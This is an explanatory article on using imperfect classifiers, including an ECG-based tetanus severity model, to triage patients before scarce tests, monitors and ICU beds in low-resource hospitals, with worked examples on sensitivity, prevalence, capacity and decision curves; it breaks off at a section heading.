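# Imperfect AI classifiers as triage before costly tests and monitoring in low-resource intensive and emergency care

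## Triage tests and the shortages they are meant to ease

Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency when a hospital cannot attend to all of them at once. A triage classifier is a statistical or machine-learning model that does part of this sorting. It turns cheap measurements, such as a heart trace from a wearable sensor, into a score that determines who goes on to a more expensive test, monitor or bed. Doctors rely on the reference test, not the classifier, for the final diagnosis. The reference test is more expensive and more accurate, and the classifier is used to ration it. Patients the classifier sends on are "flagged" and the others are "cleared".

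Imperfect triage classifiers are most clearly useful in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs, those below the World Bank's high-income line), where intensive care units (ICUs) and emergency departments often lack enough equipment and staff. A classifier too inaccurate for diagnosis may still help staff allocate equipment better than they do now, but it will also wrongly clear some severely ill patients. Whether the better allocation justifies these errors depends on the hospital as much as on the model.

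Tetanus in southern Vietnam is one example. The tetanus toxin causes muscle spasms that can stop a patient breathing, and in the worst cases it also disrupts the nerves that regulate heart rate and blood pressure. Doctors grade the disease from 1 to 4 on the Ablett scale, and grades 3 and 4, where spasms interfere with breathing, count as severe. The adult ICU at the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City admits 250 to 350 tetanus patients a year. Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *The management of tetanus in adults in an intensive care unit*, followed 180 of them. Only 28 had severe disease on arrival, but another 66 developed it in hospital, which is 43% of those who arrived with mild or moderate disease. Half of the 180 needed a ventilator, typically for 16 days. Five died (about 3%), whereas many LMIC hospitals with ventilators have reported death rates of 45 to 58%.

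A ward with more tetanus patients than monitors has to decide whom to watch closely before it is clear how severe each case will become. Lu, Ghiasi and colleagues (2022), in *Classification of Tetanus Severity in Intensive-Care Settings for Low-Income Countries*, proposed basing part of this decision on a classifier that uses the ECG from a cheap chest patch. If it predicts mild disease, staff can check the patient less often, on a normal ward.

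### What is scarce

The shortage of intensive care beds is the easiest to count. Africa has fewer than one bed per 100,000 people, compared with 34 in the United States and 29 in Germany. Among African countries, only Egypt, South Africa and Seychelles have more than five, according to *Critical care capacity in Africa* (2026). Worldwide, at least 96 countries and territories had fewer than five as of 2020, according to *Peer-to-peer tele-consultative services for critical care* (2024).

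*The African Critical Illness Outcomes Study (ACIOS)* (Baker, Scribante and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 20,000 adult inpatients on a single day in each of 180 hospitals in 22 African countries or territories. It counted patients as critically ill if they had at least one severely abnormal vital sign, and one in eight did. Of the critically ill patients, 68.6% were on general wards, and 20.7% died in hospital within a week, compared with 2.7% of the other patients. The median hospital had 265 standard beds and seven intensive care beds.

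The general-ward figure is weaker evidence of shortage than it looks. *Hospital burden of critical illness across global settings* (2025) used a similar definition in Malawi, Sri Lanka and Sweden and reported that 96.1% of critically ill patients were on general wards, even though one of the three countries, Sweden, is rich. The treatment figures are stronger evidence. Just under half of the African patients with respiratory failure were receiving oxygen, and only 13 of 173 hospitals always had all 67 items on a list of basic resources for emergency and critical care.

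Bed counts also don't show which staff and equipment a unit lacks. Kamuzu Central Hospital in Lilongwe, Malawi, has five working intensive care beds for 7.5 million people, each with a ventilator and a monitor. But *Clinical audit of cases and outcomes of patients* (2024) reports that the unit has no intensive care specialist, blood-gas analyser, ultrasound machine or portable X-ray, and that only one of its 21 nurses has critical care training. An older survey of Tanzanian referral hospitals, *Disease patterns and clinical outcomes of patients admitted in intensive care units* (2014), found one unit with 14 beds but only five cardiac monitors. In Pakistan, 39 of 106 hospitals employed an accredited intensive care physician.

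Emergency departments run short of both nurses and laboratory tests. At the University of Gondar's hospital in Ethiopia in 2021, two nurses at a time looked after the 30 beds of the middle-urgency zone. The department's own laboratory offered little beyond blood counts, blood sugar, blood grouping, urine and stool tests and a pregnancy test, so other tests went to the central laboratory (*Current patterns of care at adult emergency department*).

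Scanners are even scarcer. Africa averages 2.61 CT scanners per million people, Asia 9.97 and Europe 22.07, according to *Pediatric Stroke in Asia and Africa* (2026). These figures overstate access, because breakdowns, power cuts and out-of-pocket fees keep patients from using existing machines, as *Localized AI for stroke care in LMICs* (2026) notes for stroke. *Failure to receive prescribed imaging is associated with increased early mortality* reports that injured patients in Cameroon who did not get the imaging their doctors had prescribed were more likely to die early. Some of them may have missed the scan because they were poorer or already dying, so the association does not show how many lives scans would have saved.

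The choice of classifier should depend on which resource is scarce. A model that selects patients for blood-gas analysis would have been useless in Lilongwe, and one that frees up monitors does little for a department limited mainly by having only two nurses.

### How hospitals sort patients now

By default, intensive care units admit patients first come, first served. The university hospital in Londrina, Brazil, did so until the end of 2014, then switched to five priority levels based on how much a patient needed intensive care and how likely they were to recover. *Improved performance of an intensive care unit* (Larangeira, Mezzaroba and colleagues, 2023) compared the two periods. Hospital mortality among admitted patients fell from 47.8% to 44.2%, although the later patients were sicker on arrival. The result is only suggestive, because the second period left out patients in the lowest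 priority level, those with no prospect of recovery, which would lower mortality on its own. The researchers also had no data on patients who were refused a bed in either period.

Emergency departments more often have a written triage scale. The World Health Organization's (WHO) Emergency Triage Assessment and Treatment sorts children into three tiers by signs and symptoms. The South African Triage Scale has four levels and adds a score calculated from vital signs. The Interagency Integrated Triage Tool, from WHO, Médecins Sans Frontières and the International Committee of the Red Cross, has three colour-coded levels and uses fixed vital-sign limits instead of a score.

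*Triage systems in low-resource emergency care settings* (Mitchell, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) reviews how the interagency tool performed in Papua New Guinea. At three emergency departments, its sensitivity (the share of patients with a time-critical illness whom it flagged) was 70.0%, 70.8% and 77.8%. Health workers with limited formal training agreed closely with an experienced clinician on patients' triage colours, and an assessment took about 1.5 to 3.5 minutes. Scales from richer countries do no better on some conditions, with sensitivities for severe sepsis of 36 to 74%. The South African scale errs toward flagging too many patients. The review *Quality Improvement Initiatives in Pediatric Emergency Care in Low‐Resource Settings* (2026) reports that in a Nairobi emergency department it had a sensitivity of 92.2% and a specificity (the share of patients without the condition whom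 a test clears) of 37.7%, judged by how each visit ended.

Paper scales also need someone to apply them. Subhi, Sogbesan and colleagues (2026) placed researchers in 26 hospitals in Nigeria and Uganda between late 2023 and the end of 2024. *Pathways of emergency care for severely ill children* reports that most of these hospitals had no formal triage or rarely used it, and that guards, bystanders and students often did the first sorting. Doctors interviewed for *Physicians' experiences and perceived challenges working in an emergency setting* said their Nepalese emergency ward had abandoned a four-zone system for lack of space and resources. Staff instead sent patients to a red or a yellow side by intuition.

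The alternatives to a triage classifier are therefore arrival order, a nurse's impression, or a scale that misses a quarter of urgent cases, rather than a perfect test.

### Replacement, add-on and triage

*Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) describes the main places where a new test can enter a care pathway. A replacement test takes over from an existing test. An add-on test comes after the existing test and refines its result. A triage test comes before the existing test and determines who gets it.

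The chest patch could in principle do any of these jobs. As a replacement for the bedside monitor, it would have to be about as good as the monitor. As an add-on, it would give extra information on patients who already have a monitor, and doctors would want few false alarms, since they might respond to them with heavy treatment. As a triage test, it would help choose who gets the monitor, and it would usually need high sensitivity because no later step catches the patients it clears. Korevaar and colleagues give the example of a triage test with a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of only 30%. Such a test would still spare 30% of healthy patients further testing, and it would miss one sick patient in a thousand.

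### The measures, in 100 patients

In a hypothetical example, a ward assesses 100 patients, 20 of whom have or will develop severe disease, and a classifier flags 40 of the 100.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not severe | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of assessed patients who have the condition, here 20%. The rows give sensitivity (16 of 20 severe patients flagged, or 80%) and specificity (56 of 80 non-severe patients cleared, or 70%). The four severe patients in the "cleared" column are the false negatives, or missed cases. The columns show a doctor at the bedside what a result means for the patient. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are severe, 16 of 40, or 40%. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who are not severe, 56 of 60, or 93%.

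Predictive values change with prevalence even if the classifier stays the same. If the number of severe patients rises to 50, roughly the proportion in the Vietnamese cohort, the same sensitivity and specificity produce 45 cleared patients, ten of them severe, and the negative predictive value drops to 78%. In Papua New Guinea, the interagency tool predicted hospital admission with higher sensitivity and specificity at Mount Hagen than at ANGAU Memorial, yet its positive predictive value was 12.2% at Mount Hagen and 30.2% at ANGAU. These figures imply that about 2% of patients needed admission at Mount Hagen and about 15% at ANGAU.

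Most classifiers produce a score, and the ward chooses a threshold above which it flags a patient. A lower threshold might catch 18 of the 20 severe patients but also flag 40 of the other 80. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen severe patient scores above a randomly chosen non-severe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A good AUC does not guarantee a usable threshold. Korevaar and colleagues complain that studies very often choose the threshold with a formula such as Youden's index, which gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, and end up with both too low for any decision. They recommend that researchers set minimum acceptable values beforehand by asking how many misses and false alarms per 100 patients the clinic can accept.

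### Why accuracy alone does not settle it

If the ward in the table has 40 monitors and assigns them in order of arrival, and arrival order is unrelated to severity, about eight of the 20 severe patients get one. With the classifier, 16 do, about twice as many. If the ward has 100 monitors, every severe patient gets one without the classifier, but four miss out with it. The table is the same in both cases, yet the classifier helps in the first and does harm in the second.

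How a triage test is used matters as much as the supply of the costlier test. A clinical score for pneumonia in ventilated patients has a pooled sensitivity of 65% and specificity of 64%, and Jones, Suklan and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing ventilator-associated pneumonia (VAP) in UK NHS ICUs*, note that the Infectious Diseases Society of America advises against using it to guide antibiotics. That advice seems right where the score would replace laboratory confirmation, but a score of similar accuracy might still help choose which patients a single overworked laboratory should test first.

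A triage test's value also depends on the care available to the patients it flags. A monitor that shows falling oxygen levels does not help patients on a ward without oxygen. How many misses are tolerable depends on what happens to the patients the test clears. For blood clots in the lung, doctors commonly accept a rule for skipping the scan only if no more than 3% of the patients it clears have a clot within the next three months. In the table, 4 of the 60 cleared patients, nearly 7%, are severe.

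### Ordering a queue, withholding a test, reducing monitoring

Discussions of triage classifiers tend to run together three uses that carry quite different risks.

When a classifier orders a queue that eventually clears, everyone still gets the scan or examination. Patients whose illness the classifier misses wait longer than they should, and the harm depends on how long they wait. If the queue never clears, the patients at the back don't get the test, so the hospital is withholding it from them even if nobody decided to.

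A patient cleared by the classifier gets no scan or blood test, and if the classifier was wrong, the mistake goes uncorrected until something prompts a second look. But the patient usually remains under ordinary observation, and a doctor who sees them getting worse can order the test a few hours later.

Wrongly reducing monitoring is the hardest of these mistakes to undo, because it removes the observations that would reveal it. In Ho Chi Minh City, 66 of 152 tetanus patients who were initially non-severe later developed severe disease, and a patient wrongly cleared for a normal ward would be checked less often during the days when this happens. Mitchell and colleagues stress that staff must reassess patients whom a triage tool first puts in a non-urgent category, since any tool assesses them at only one moment. Reassessment takes nurses' time, and the reason for cutting monitoring was a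 shortage of nurses. By the time staff notice that a patient has worsened, another patient may have the bed and the monitor.

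## Decision models: when an inaccurate classifier still helps

Before deploying a triage classifier, a hospital can estimate how many tests it would save and how many severely ill patients it would wrongly clear, using only the classifier's sensitivity and specificity and the prevalence of the condition. The estimate is crude, and some of its assumptions fail in ways that matter. But it shows why a classifier that a well-equipped hospital should reject may be worth using in a hospital with few scanners or monitors.

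### Tests avoided and cases missed

Let p stand for prevalence, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, each as a fraction of 1. Patients with the condition make up p of the total, and the classifier flags a share Se of them. It also wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of everyone else. Adding the two groups gives

share flagged = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

All other patients go without the reference test, so

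tests avoided = 1 − share flagged

Some of these patients have the condition. As a share of all the patients assessed,

cases missed = p(1 − Se)

When the condition is rare, specificity largely determines how many tests the hospital saves, because most patients don't have the condition and every false alarm uses up a test. Specificity does not affect the number of missed cases.

The table below applies the formulas to a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.85, close to what Lu and colleagues reported for their tetanus classifier.

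| Out of 100 patients | If 50 are severe | If 5 are severe |
|---|---|---|
| Severe and flagged | 41 | 4.1 |
| Not severe but flagged | 7.5 | 14.3 |
| Cleared | 51.5 | 81.7 |
| Severe among the cleared | 9 | 0.9 |

On a ward where half the patients are severe cases, about one in six of the patients the device clears is severe. If only 5% are severe cases, the figure falls to about one in 90. Using the device to send patients to a normal ward could be reasonable in the second setting but would be dangerous in the first.

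### Why scarcity changes which test is better

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many laboratories could not run enough molecular (PCR) tests. Rapid antigen tests might have eased the load, but regulators set demanding standards for them. The UK regulator wanted 97% sensitivity and 99% specificity from tests used for triage. Bouttell and Hawkins (2021), in *Evaluation of Triage Tests When Existing Test Capacity Is Constrained*, asked whether a much less accurate test could still help.

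One study compared a real antigen strip, whose sensitivity was 50% and specificity 95.9%, to a hypothetical test with the two figures swapped. The comparison used PCR as the reference test and a prevalence of 5%. The strip's figures came from an evaluation of 425 samples, of which just under 2% were positive. That implies only about eight infected people, so the 50% is very uncertain, but the comparison works for any test of roughly this kind.

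Suppose first that the laboratory can test everyone, and that 50 of 1,000 people are infected. The strip avoids 936 PCR tests and misses 25 of the 50 cases. Its mirror image avoids only 477 tests but misses about two cases. The strip therefore saves 459 more tests and misses about 23 more cases, or about 20 tests saved per additional missed case. Few hospitals would accept that trade for a serious disease.

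Now suppose the laboratory can run only 1,000 PCR tests and has a very long queue. Without triage it finds 50 cases. The strip flags 6.4% of people, so the laboratory can screen about 15,600 people before the tests run out. Of those flagged, 39.1% are infected, so the laboratory finds 391 cases. The mirror image flags about 52%, so the laboratory can screen only about 1,900 people and finds 92 cases. Bouttell and Hawkins call the ratio of cases found with and without triage the effective expansion of capacity. It is 7.8 for the strip and 1.8 for the mirror image.

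effective expansion = positive predictive value / p = Se / share flagged

The strip wrongly clears another 391 infected people, but most of them would have gone untested without triage, because the laboratory could have tested only one in 16 of those 15,600 people. Bouttell and Hawkins therefore do not count false negatives at triage as missed cases when capacity is the limit. They make an exception for negative results that change behaviour, since an infected person might stop isolating. Similarly, a nurse who would have kept an eye on an untested patient might watch them less closely once the classifier has cleared them.

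The preference changes because capacity changes the price of each error. With ample tests, a false alarm costs one test and a miss costs a patient their diagnosis. With too few tests, a false alarm takes a test away from somebody else, who may be infected, while a laboratory with a long queue can use the test that a missed patient would have had on another likely case. Rearranging the formula shows what matters in the second situation:

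effective expansion = 1 / [p + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)/Se]

The result depends on prevalence and on the ratio of Se to 1 − Sp, which is how many times more likely the classifier is to flag a patient with the condition than one without it. The ratio is about 12 for the strip and 1.9 for the mirror image. The expansion cannot exceed 1/p, so triage can multiply the cases found by up to 20 at 5% prevalence but at most double them at 50%. The expansion is greater than 1, meaning that triage beats testing at random, whenever Se and Sp add up to more than 1. Even a classifier only slightly better than a coin toss meets this condition.

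One of the paper's examples is misleading. Bouttell and Hawkins write that a laboratory with 1,000 reference tests could test 2,330 people if it first used a triage test with 50% sensitivity and 80% specificity. By their own formula, the laboratory could triage about 4,650 people, and would find as many cases as 2,330 reference tests would without triage. A planner who ordered triage kits for 2,330 people would leave half the reference tests unused.

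The 7.8-fold figure also holds only when more than 15 people are waiting for each available test, which is rare on wards. The next table shows the number of cases found in a fixed group of 1,000 people, 50 of them infected, when flagged patients are tested first and any remaining tests go to randomly chosen cleared patients.

| Reference tests available | No triage | Antigen strip first | Mirror image first |
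|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 200 | 10 | 29 | 18 |
| 400 | 20 | 34 | 37 |
| 600 | 30 | 39 | 48 |

The strip is better when the laboratory can test less than about 36% of the group, and its mirror image is better above that. When its capacity changes, a hospital with a machine-learning classifier can move the threshold instead of buying a different test.

Intensive care records show how much staff capacity limits the choice of threshold. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* describes a model that predicts death within 30 days from the first six hours of an intensive care stay. To catch 90% of the deaths in one American database, staff would have had to review 37 of every 100 patients. In another they would have had to review 75, which leaves little benefit from triage. If staff had time to review only ten of every 100 patients, they would have caught 52% of the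 deaths in the first database and 34% in the second, compared with 10% if they had picked patients at random. For a unit that can monitor only ten of every 100 patients, the 52% and 34% figures are the relevant ones, not the results at the 90% setting.

### Twenty monitors for 100 patients

The tetanus-like ward has 100 patients, 50 of them severe, but only 20 monitors. Allocating the monitors at random would give one to ten severe patients on average. The classifier, with a sensitivity of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.85, flags about 49 patients, of whom 85% are severe. Giving the monitors only to flagged patients would therefore cover about 17 severe patients.

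That leaves 33 severe patients without a monitor. The classifier wrongly cleared nine of them and correctly flagged the other 24, but the ward had no monitors left. Even a perfect classifier could reach only 20 severe patients, three more than the imperfect one, whereas ten extra monitors would reach eight or nine more. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) reports the same pattern in a mathematical model and in German records of job seekers at risk of long-term unemployment. When an agency can screen far fewer people than need help, a small increase in capacity helps more than a small improvement in prediction. The paper adds that costs can reverse this advice, and a software update may well be cheaper than ten monitors. Still, a hospital in this position has little reason to wait for a more accurate classifier.

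Triage does harm when monitors are plentiful and cleared patients never get one, as on the ward with 100 monitors described earlier. The harm begins when the share of patients the hospital can monitor exceeds the classifier's sensitivity, which here means more than 82 monitors. Giving spare monitors to cleared patients prevents this harm.

### Doctors do not allocate at random

Comparing 17 with ten overstates the classifier's benefit, because competent doctors don't assign monitors at random. A fair comparison would use the patients doctors would have chosen, so the classifier's benefit depends on how well doctors choose.

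*Triage capabilities of medical trainees in Ghana* gives a rough measure of how accurately trainees triage. Senior medical students and junior doctors sorted written cases with the South African Triage Scale. Judged against an expert panel's answers, sensitivity was 54% for the students and 55% for the doctors, and specificity was 84% for both. If the doctors on the tetanus-like ward were that accurate, about 77% of the patients they picked would be severe, and their 20 monitors would reach 15 or 16 severe patients. The classifier's advantage would shrink from seven patients to one or two.

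With 49 monitors, the gap widens again. The classifier would reach 41 severe patients. The doctors would run out of patients they thought were severe after about 36 monitors, and would reach about 32 severe patients in total if they gave out the rest at random. So compared with a doctor who recognises the obvious cases but misses many others, a classifier may help most when capacity is moderately limited, and little when it is extremely limited.

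These figures are only a guide, because the trainees read about patients rather than examining them, and their sensitivity is averaged over several levels of urgency. Experienced doctors at the bedside may do considerably better. *Deep Learning for Identification of Acute Illness and Facial Cues of Illness* notes that the many risk scores for early recognition of acute illness have performed unevenly or worse than clinicians' informed judgement. Existing scores can also be hard to beat. On about 113,000 stays in one of the two American databases, the 30-day mortality model had an AUC of 0.72, while APACHE IVa, an established intensive care score, had an AUC of 0.87. The comparison favours APACHE IVa, which uses 24 hours of data to the model's six, but it is still relevant to a unit that already calculates APACHE scores.

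Doctors also consider whether a monitor would help the patient, which a severity classifier leaves out. *When predictions are used to allocate scarce health care resources* points out that the useful prediction in rationing is the difference between a patient's outcome with the resource and without it. Researchers can hardly ever estimate that reliably from ordinary hospital records, so they use the patient's overall risk instead. In intensive care, high risk doesn't always mean high benefit, because some of the patients at highest risk will die regardless of treatment. Ferzana (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, simulated 500 patients competing for 30 monitored beds and 50 scans. Allocating by expected benefit did 45–60% better than random allocation, but only 18–25% better than a simple cut-off on predicted risk. Because the simulation assumes away the difficulty of estimating each patient's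 benefit, it mostly illustrates how much the reported gain depends on the comparator.

A fair test on a real ward would therefore give doctors the same 20 monitors with and without the classifier's score, and count how many severely ill patients get a monitor each time. The score may also work best when doctors combine it with what they see.

### When the savings are worth the misses

If the hospital could test everyone, the case for triage rests on a trade between savings and harm. Per patient assessed, triage breaks even when

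(tests avoided × cost of a reference test) − cost of triage = cases missed × harm of each miss

and it is worthwhile when the left side is larger. Suppose the classifier costs a twentieth as much to run as the reference test. With a sensitivity of 0.82, a specificity of 0.85 and 50% prevalence, triage saves 0.515 tests per patient, less 0.05 for its own cost, and misses 0.09 cases. Dividing 0.465 by 0.09 shows that triage pays only if missing a severe case is no worse than wasting about five reference tests. At 5% prevalence the limit rises to about 85 tests. For a disease as dangerous as tetanus, a ward that could monitor everyone should not accept the first bargain.

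Scarcity changes this calculation too, because a laboratory with too few tests still runs every test it can. Triage therefore saves it nothing, but finds more cases for the added expense. In the COVID-19 example, the laboratory needs about 46 triage tests to find one more case than it would without triage, whether it uses the antigen strip or its mirror image. The strip is better only because the laboratory can use it for much longer before the PCR tests run out.

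The awkward term is the harm of a miss, which has no market price. Decision-curve analysis gets around this by asking doctors a question they can answer: how high must a patient's risk be before you would order the test? The answer is the threshold probability. It is a statement about a doctor's priorities, unlike the threshold on a classifier's score, though one can use it to set the other. As *The continuous net benefit* (2024) sets out, the threshold probability contains the relative harm of the two errors. Call it t. At a risk of exactly t the doctor is undecided, so the expected gain from testing a patient who has the condition must equal the expected loss from testing one who doesn't:

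t × (harm of a miss) = (1 − t) × (harm of a false alarm)

Choosing to act only when the risk is at least t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as harmful as a false alarm. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer but not below. This means he rates a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. At a 10% threshold, the ratio is nine.

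Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, then define

net benefit = Se × p − (1 − Sp) × (1 − p) × w, where w = t/(1 − t)

The first term counts the true cases that the classifier flags. The second subtracts the false alarms, each weighted by w because a false alarm is less serious than a miss. A net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding seven true cases per 100 patients with no false alarms. A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of values of t for the classifier, for testing everyone and for testing nobody.

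Leaving aside the cost of triage, the formula implies that a classifier of fixed accuracy beats both monitoring everyone and monitoring no one when t lies between the share of severe cases among cleared patients and the share among flagged patients. In the ward with 50% prevalence, those shares are 17.5% and 85%. A doctor who would monitor anyone with a 10% risk (t = 10%) should therefore ignore the classifier there and monitor everyone, if there are enough monitors. At 5% prevalence the shares are 1.1% and 22%, so the same doctor should use the classifier.

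Near the lower limit the gain is small. At 50% prevalence and a threshold probability of 20%, the classifier's net benefit is 0.391, against 0.375 for monitoring everyone. Vickers and colleagues account for the burden of triage by asking how many patients a doctor would test to find one case if the test were perfect. If the answer is 50, they subtract 1/50 from the classifier's net benefit. That 0.02 is larger than the 0.016 gain here.

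Standard decision curves also leave out capacity. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, correct this with a "realized" net benefit, which counts only the patients whom the hospital has room to treat. On the ward with 20 monitors, at the 20% threshold probability, this correction lowers the classifier's net benefit from 0.39 to 0.16, while random allocation achieves 0.075. In their hypothetical unit with three free intensive care beds, including the limit changed which strategy was best. Letting staff convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovered part of the lost benefit, though each false alarm then did more harm.

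Scarcity makes poor calibration, a common fault, less serious. Vickers and colleagues consider a model whose predicted risks are all ten times too low. Its AUC would not change, because the patients would stay in the same order, but a patient with a 40% risk would appear to have a 4% risk and miss the test. A ward that gives its 20 monitors to the 20 patients with the highest scores would still choose the same patients, but a ward that uses a fixed cut-off would wrongly clear many.

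Few developers do these calculations. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of machine-learning models in cardiac surgery, found that most studies did not include decision-curve analysis. In the large comparison that did, the models had a modest advantage over the established score.

### D-dimer before a CT scan

The best-established triage test of this kind, D-dimer, does not use AI. It measures a protein fragment that enters the blood when the body breaks down a clot. Doctors use it to help decide who needs a CT scan for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung. CT shows these clots well, but it is expensive, needs skilled staff and exposes the patient to radiation. A normal D-dimer level makes an embolism unlikely, so the test can spare people a scan. A raised level is only weak evidence of an embolism because the test's specificity is about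 50%, which makes D-dimer a very poor diagnostic test on its own.

The American College of Cardiology's *First AHA/ACC acute pulmonary embolism guideline* (2026) recommends a D-dimer blood test only when the doctor puts the probability of an embolism below 50%, followed by imaging if the level is raised. Patients above 50% go straight to imaging, because an embolism is likely enough that a normal D-dimer would still leave too much risk that they have one. This is the same prevalence effect as in the tetanus example.

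*YEARS clinical decision rule for diagnosing pulmonary embolism* reports primary care data that can be used in the formulas. The YEARS rule combines three clinical questions with a D-dimer limit of 1,000 ng/mL for patients with no positive answers and 500 ng/mL for the rest. Of 748 patients, 41 had an embolism. The rule flagged 38 of them and 107 patients without one. It cleared the other 603, three of whom had an embolism and survived. The sensitivity was 93%, the specificity 85% and the prevalence 5.5%, close to the figures for the tetanus classifier in the 5% column. Four in five patients could have gone without a scan, and one in 200 of those cleared had an embolism. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a prevalence of 50%, about one in 13 cleared patients would have had one.

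The three missed patients were among 134 who had D-dimer levels between 500 and 1,000 and no positive answers. With a single limit of 500, all 134 would have had a scan. The higher limit therefore avoided about 44 other scans for each clot it missed, and the break-even condition determines whether that is a good trade.

The largest study of such rules, *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings* (Geersing, Takada and colleagues, 2022), pooled 23 studies and 35,248 patients. Sensitivity was above 93% in every setting, but the share of patients each rule cleared and the share of those cleared who had a clot differed widely. In primary care, where 9% of patients had an embolism, rules that used D-dimer cleared 38–62% of patients, and at most 0.7% of those cleared had a clot. Among patients in hospital or nursing homes, where 24% had an embolism, these rules cleared only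 15–30%, and between 1.7% and 5.1% of those cleared had a clot. No rule was acceptable for this last group under the limits that a specialist society had proposed for planning studies, which ranged from about 0.7% to 2%. This should concern anyone planning triage on a ward, because intensive care patients resemble the inpatients much more than they resemble primary care patients.

A less accurate test can still be safe if doctors use it only on lower-risk patients. *Excluding pulmonary embolism in primary care using the Wells-rule* examined two cheap bedside D-dimer tests among outpatients, 20% of whom had an embolism. Both tests missed too many clots when combined with the usual cut-off on the Wells score, a checklist of clinical signs. They met the safety limit only when used for patients with lower scores. One test could then rule out an embolism in 24% of patients and the other in 12%,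 compared with 35% for the laboratory test. This may be the most useful D-dimer finding for poorly equipped hospitals. An inaccurate classifier for tetanus or sepsis might likewise be safe for patients whom a doctor already thinks unlikely to deteriorate, though it would then free fewer monitors.

### Which assumptions fail in practice

Bouttell and Hawkins treat the reference test as perfect, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Even CT is imperfect. Geersing and colleagues cite a 1.2% rate of clots in the three months after a normal scan, and 6.3% for high-risk patients. A triage rule that misses 1% may therefore be about as safe as scanning everybody, and comparing it with a perfect test would make it look worse than it is. Some of the "missed" clots in their data were also probably too small to matter, and counting them makes the triage rule seem to miss more than it does. Bedside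 monitoring is an even weaker standard, because it helps only if somebody is watching when the patient gets worse.

If the reference test does make mistakes, the share of cases caught depends on whether the two tests miss the same patients. If the triage classifier has a sensitivity of 0.82 and the reference test 0.90, the two in sequence catch 74% of cases when their errors are independent, up to 82% when they tend to miss the same patients, and as few as 72% when they miss different ones. Some models avoid this problem by measuring the triage test's sensitivity only among cases that the reference test can detect, as *Optimal Triage Test Characteristics* does for tuberculosis. Independence matters even more when staff repeat the classifier. If its errors on different days were independent, a second reading of the nine severe patients it wrongly cleared would leave only one or two undetected.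 But a patient whose heart trace looked mild on Monday despite severe disease may well look mild on Tuesday too.

The formulas also hold sensitivity and specificity constant as prevalence changes, but the D-dimer data contradict this. With the Wells rule and a fixed D-dimer cutoff, specificity was 41% in primary care and 20% among inpatients, probably because other illnesses in hospital patients also raise D-dimer. A classifier moved from a clinic to a ward of sicker patients is likely to produce a similar rise in false alarms.

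Prevalence changes when triage widens the group of people tested. Bouttell and Hawkins assume that patients who previously went without the reference test are as likely to have the disease as those who got it. If doctors had been choosing sensibly whom to test, the untested patients are less likely to have it. Suppose 5% of the people whom the laboratory used to test were infected, but only 2% of the wider group are. The antigen strip then multiplies the number of cases found by about four, compared with 7.8 in the original calculation. In poor countries the calculation may instead underestimate the gain, since patients often miss a test because they cannot pay for it.

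A cheap first test can also lead doctors to investigate patients they otherwise would not have. *Guidelines for the Initial Assessment of Respiratory Distress in the Emergency Department* links the diagnostic strategies for pulmonary embolism to growing overuse of imaging and laboratory tests. If doctors order a D-dimer for every breathless patient, false positives can lead to more scans than the rule avoids.

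For tetanus, prevalence depends on whether the classifier is meant to detect disease that is already severe or predict who will become severe. In the Vietnamese cohort, 16% of patients had severe disease on arrival and 52% had it at some point in their stay. With a sensitivity of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.85 for detecting disease that is already severe, about one in 27 cleared patients would have severe disease at that moment. Even if the classifier were equally accurate at the harder task of predicting who will become severe, about one in five cleared patients would go on to develop severe disease.

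## Retrospective accuracy studies

The calculations so far assume that the tetanus classifier's reported sensitivity of 0.82 and specificity of 0.85 are correct. Both figures come from a retrospective accuracy study, in which researchers run a model on measurements that a hospital has already collected, from patients whose condition they already know, and count how often it classifies them correctly. Such studies are cheap and safe because they don't change anyone's care. They provide much of the evidence on triage classifiers for poorly equipped hospitals.

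### How the tetanus classifier works

Lu and colleagues had 178 heart recordings from 110 patients with tetanus at the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City, and labelled each recording mild or severe by the patient's Ablett grade. Patients wore an ePatch, a small heart monitor stuck to the chest, for about 24 hours after admission and again on day 5. Doctors graded the patients without reference to the model, so the study avoids verification bias, which arises when mainly flagged patients get the reference test.

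Heart traces record voltage over time, but the chosen network works on images. Lu and colleagues filtered out muscle and electrical noise, cut 30 one-minute windows from each recording, and converted each window into a spectrogram, an image of the signal's strength at each frequency over time. They used a logarithmic scale to make the low frequencies easier to see.

The classifier is a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters over the picture to detect local patterns such as edges and combines these patterns over several layers. After each block of layers, channel-wise attention gives every filter's output a weight between 0 and 1, so that the more informative outputs count for more. The last layer produces a probability that the disease is severe. The network had an AUC of 0.84 on the test windows. Windows of 20 to 50 seconds also worked, but 5 or 10 seconds was too short.

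Lu and colleagues' classifier detects disease that is already severe, since its label is probably the patient's grade on the day of the recording. About 44% of the recordings are labelled severe. *Heart Rate Variability Measured from Wearable Devices*, a clinical paper by Ho, Cattrall and colleagues on what appear to be the same 110 patients, reports grades for both days, and 46% of those are severe. Lu and colleagues leave predicting day 5 from day 1 to future work, though a ward needs that prediction to decide whom to watch.

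### Seven severe recordings

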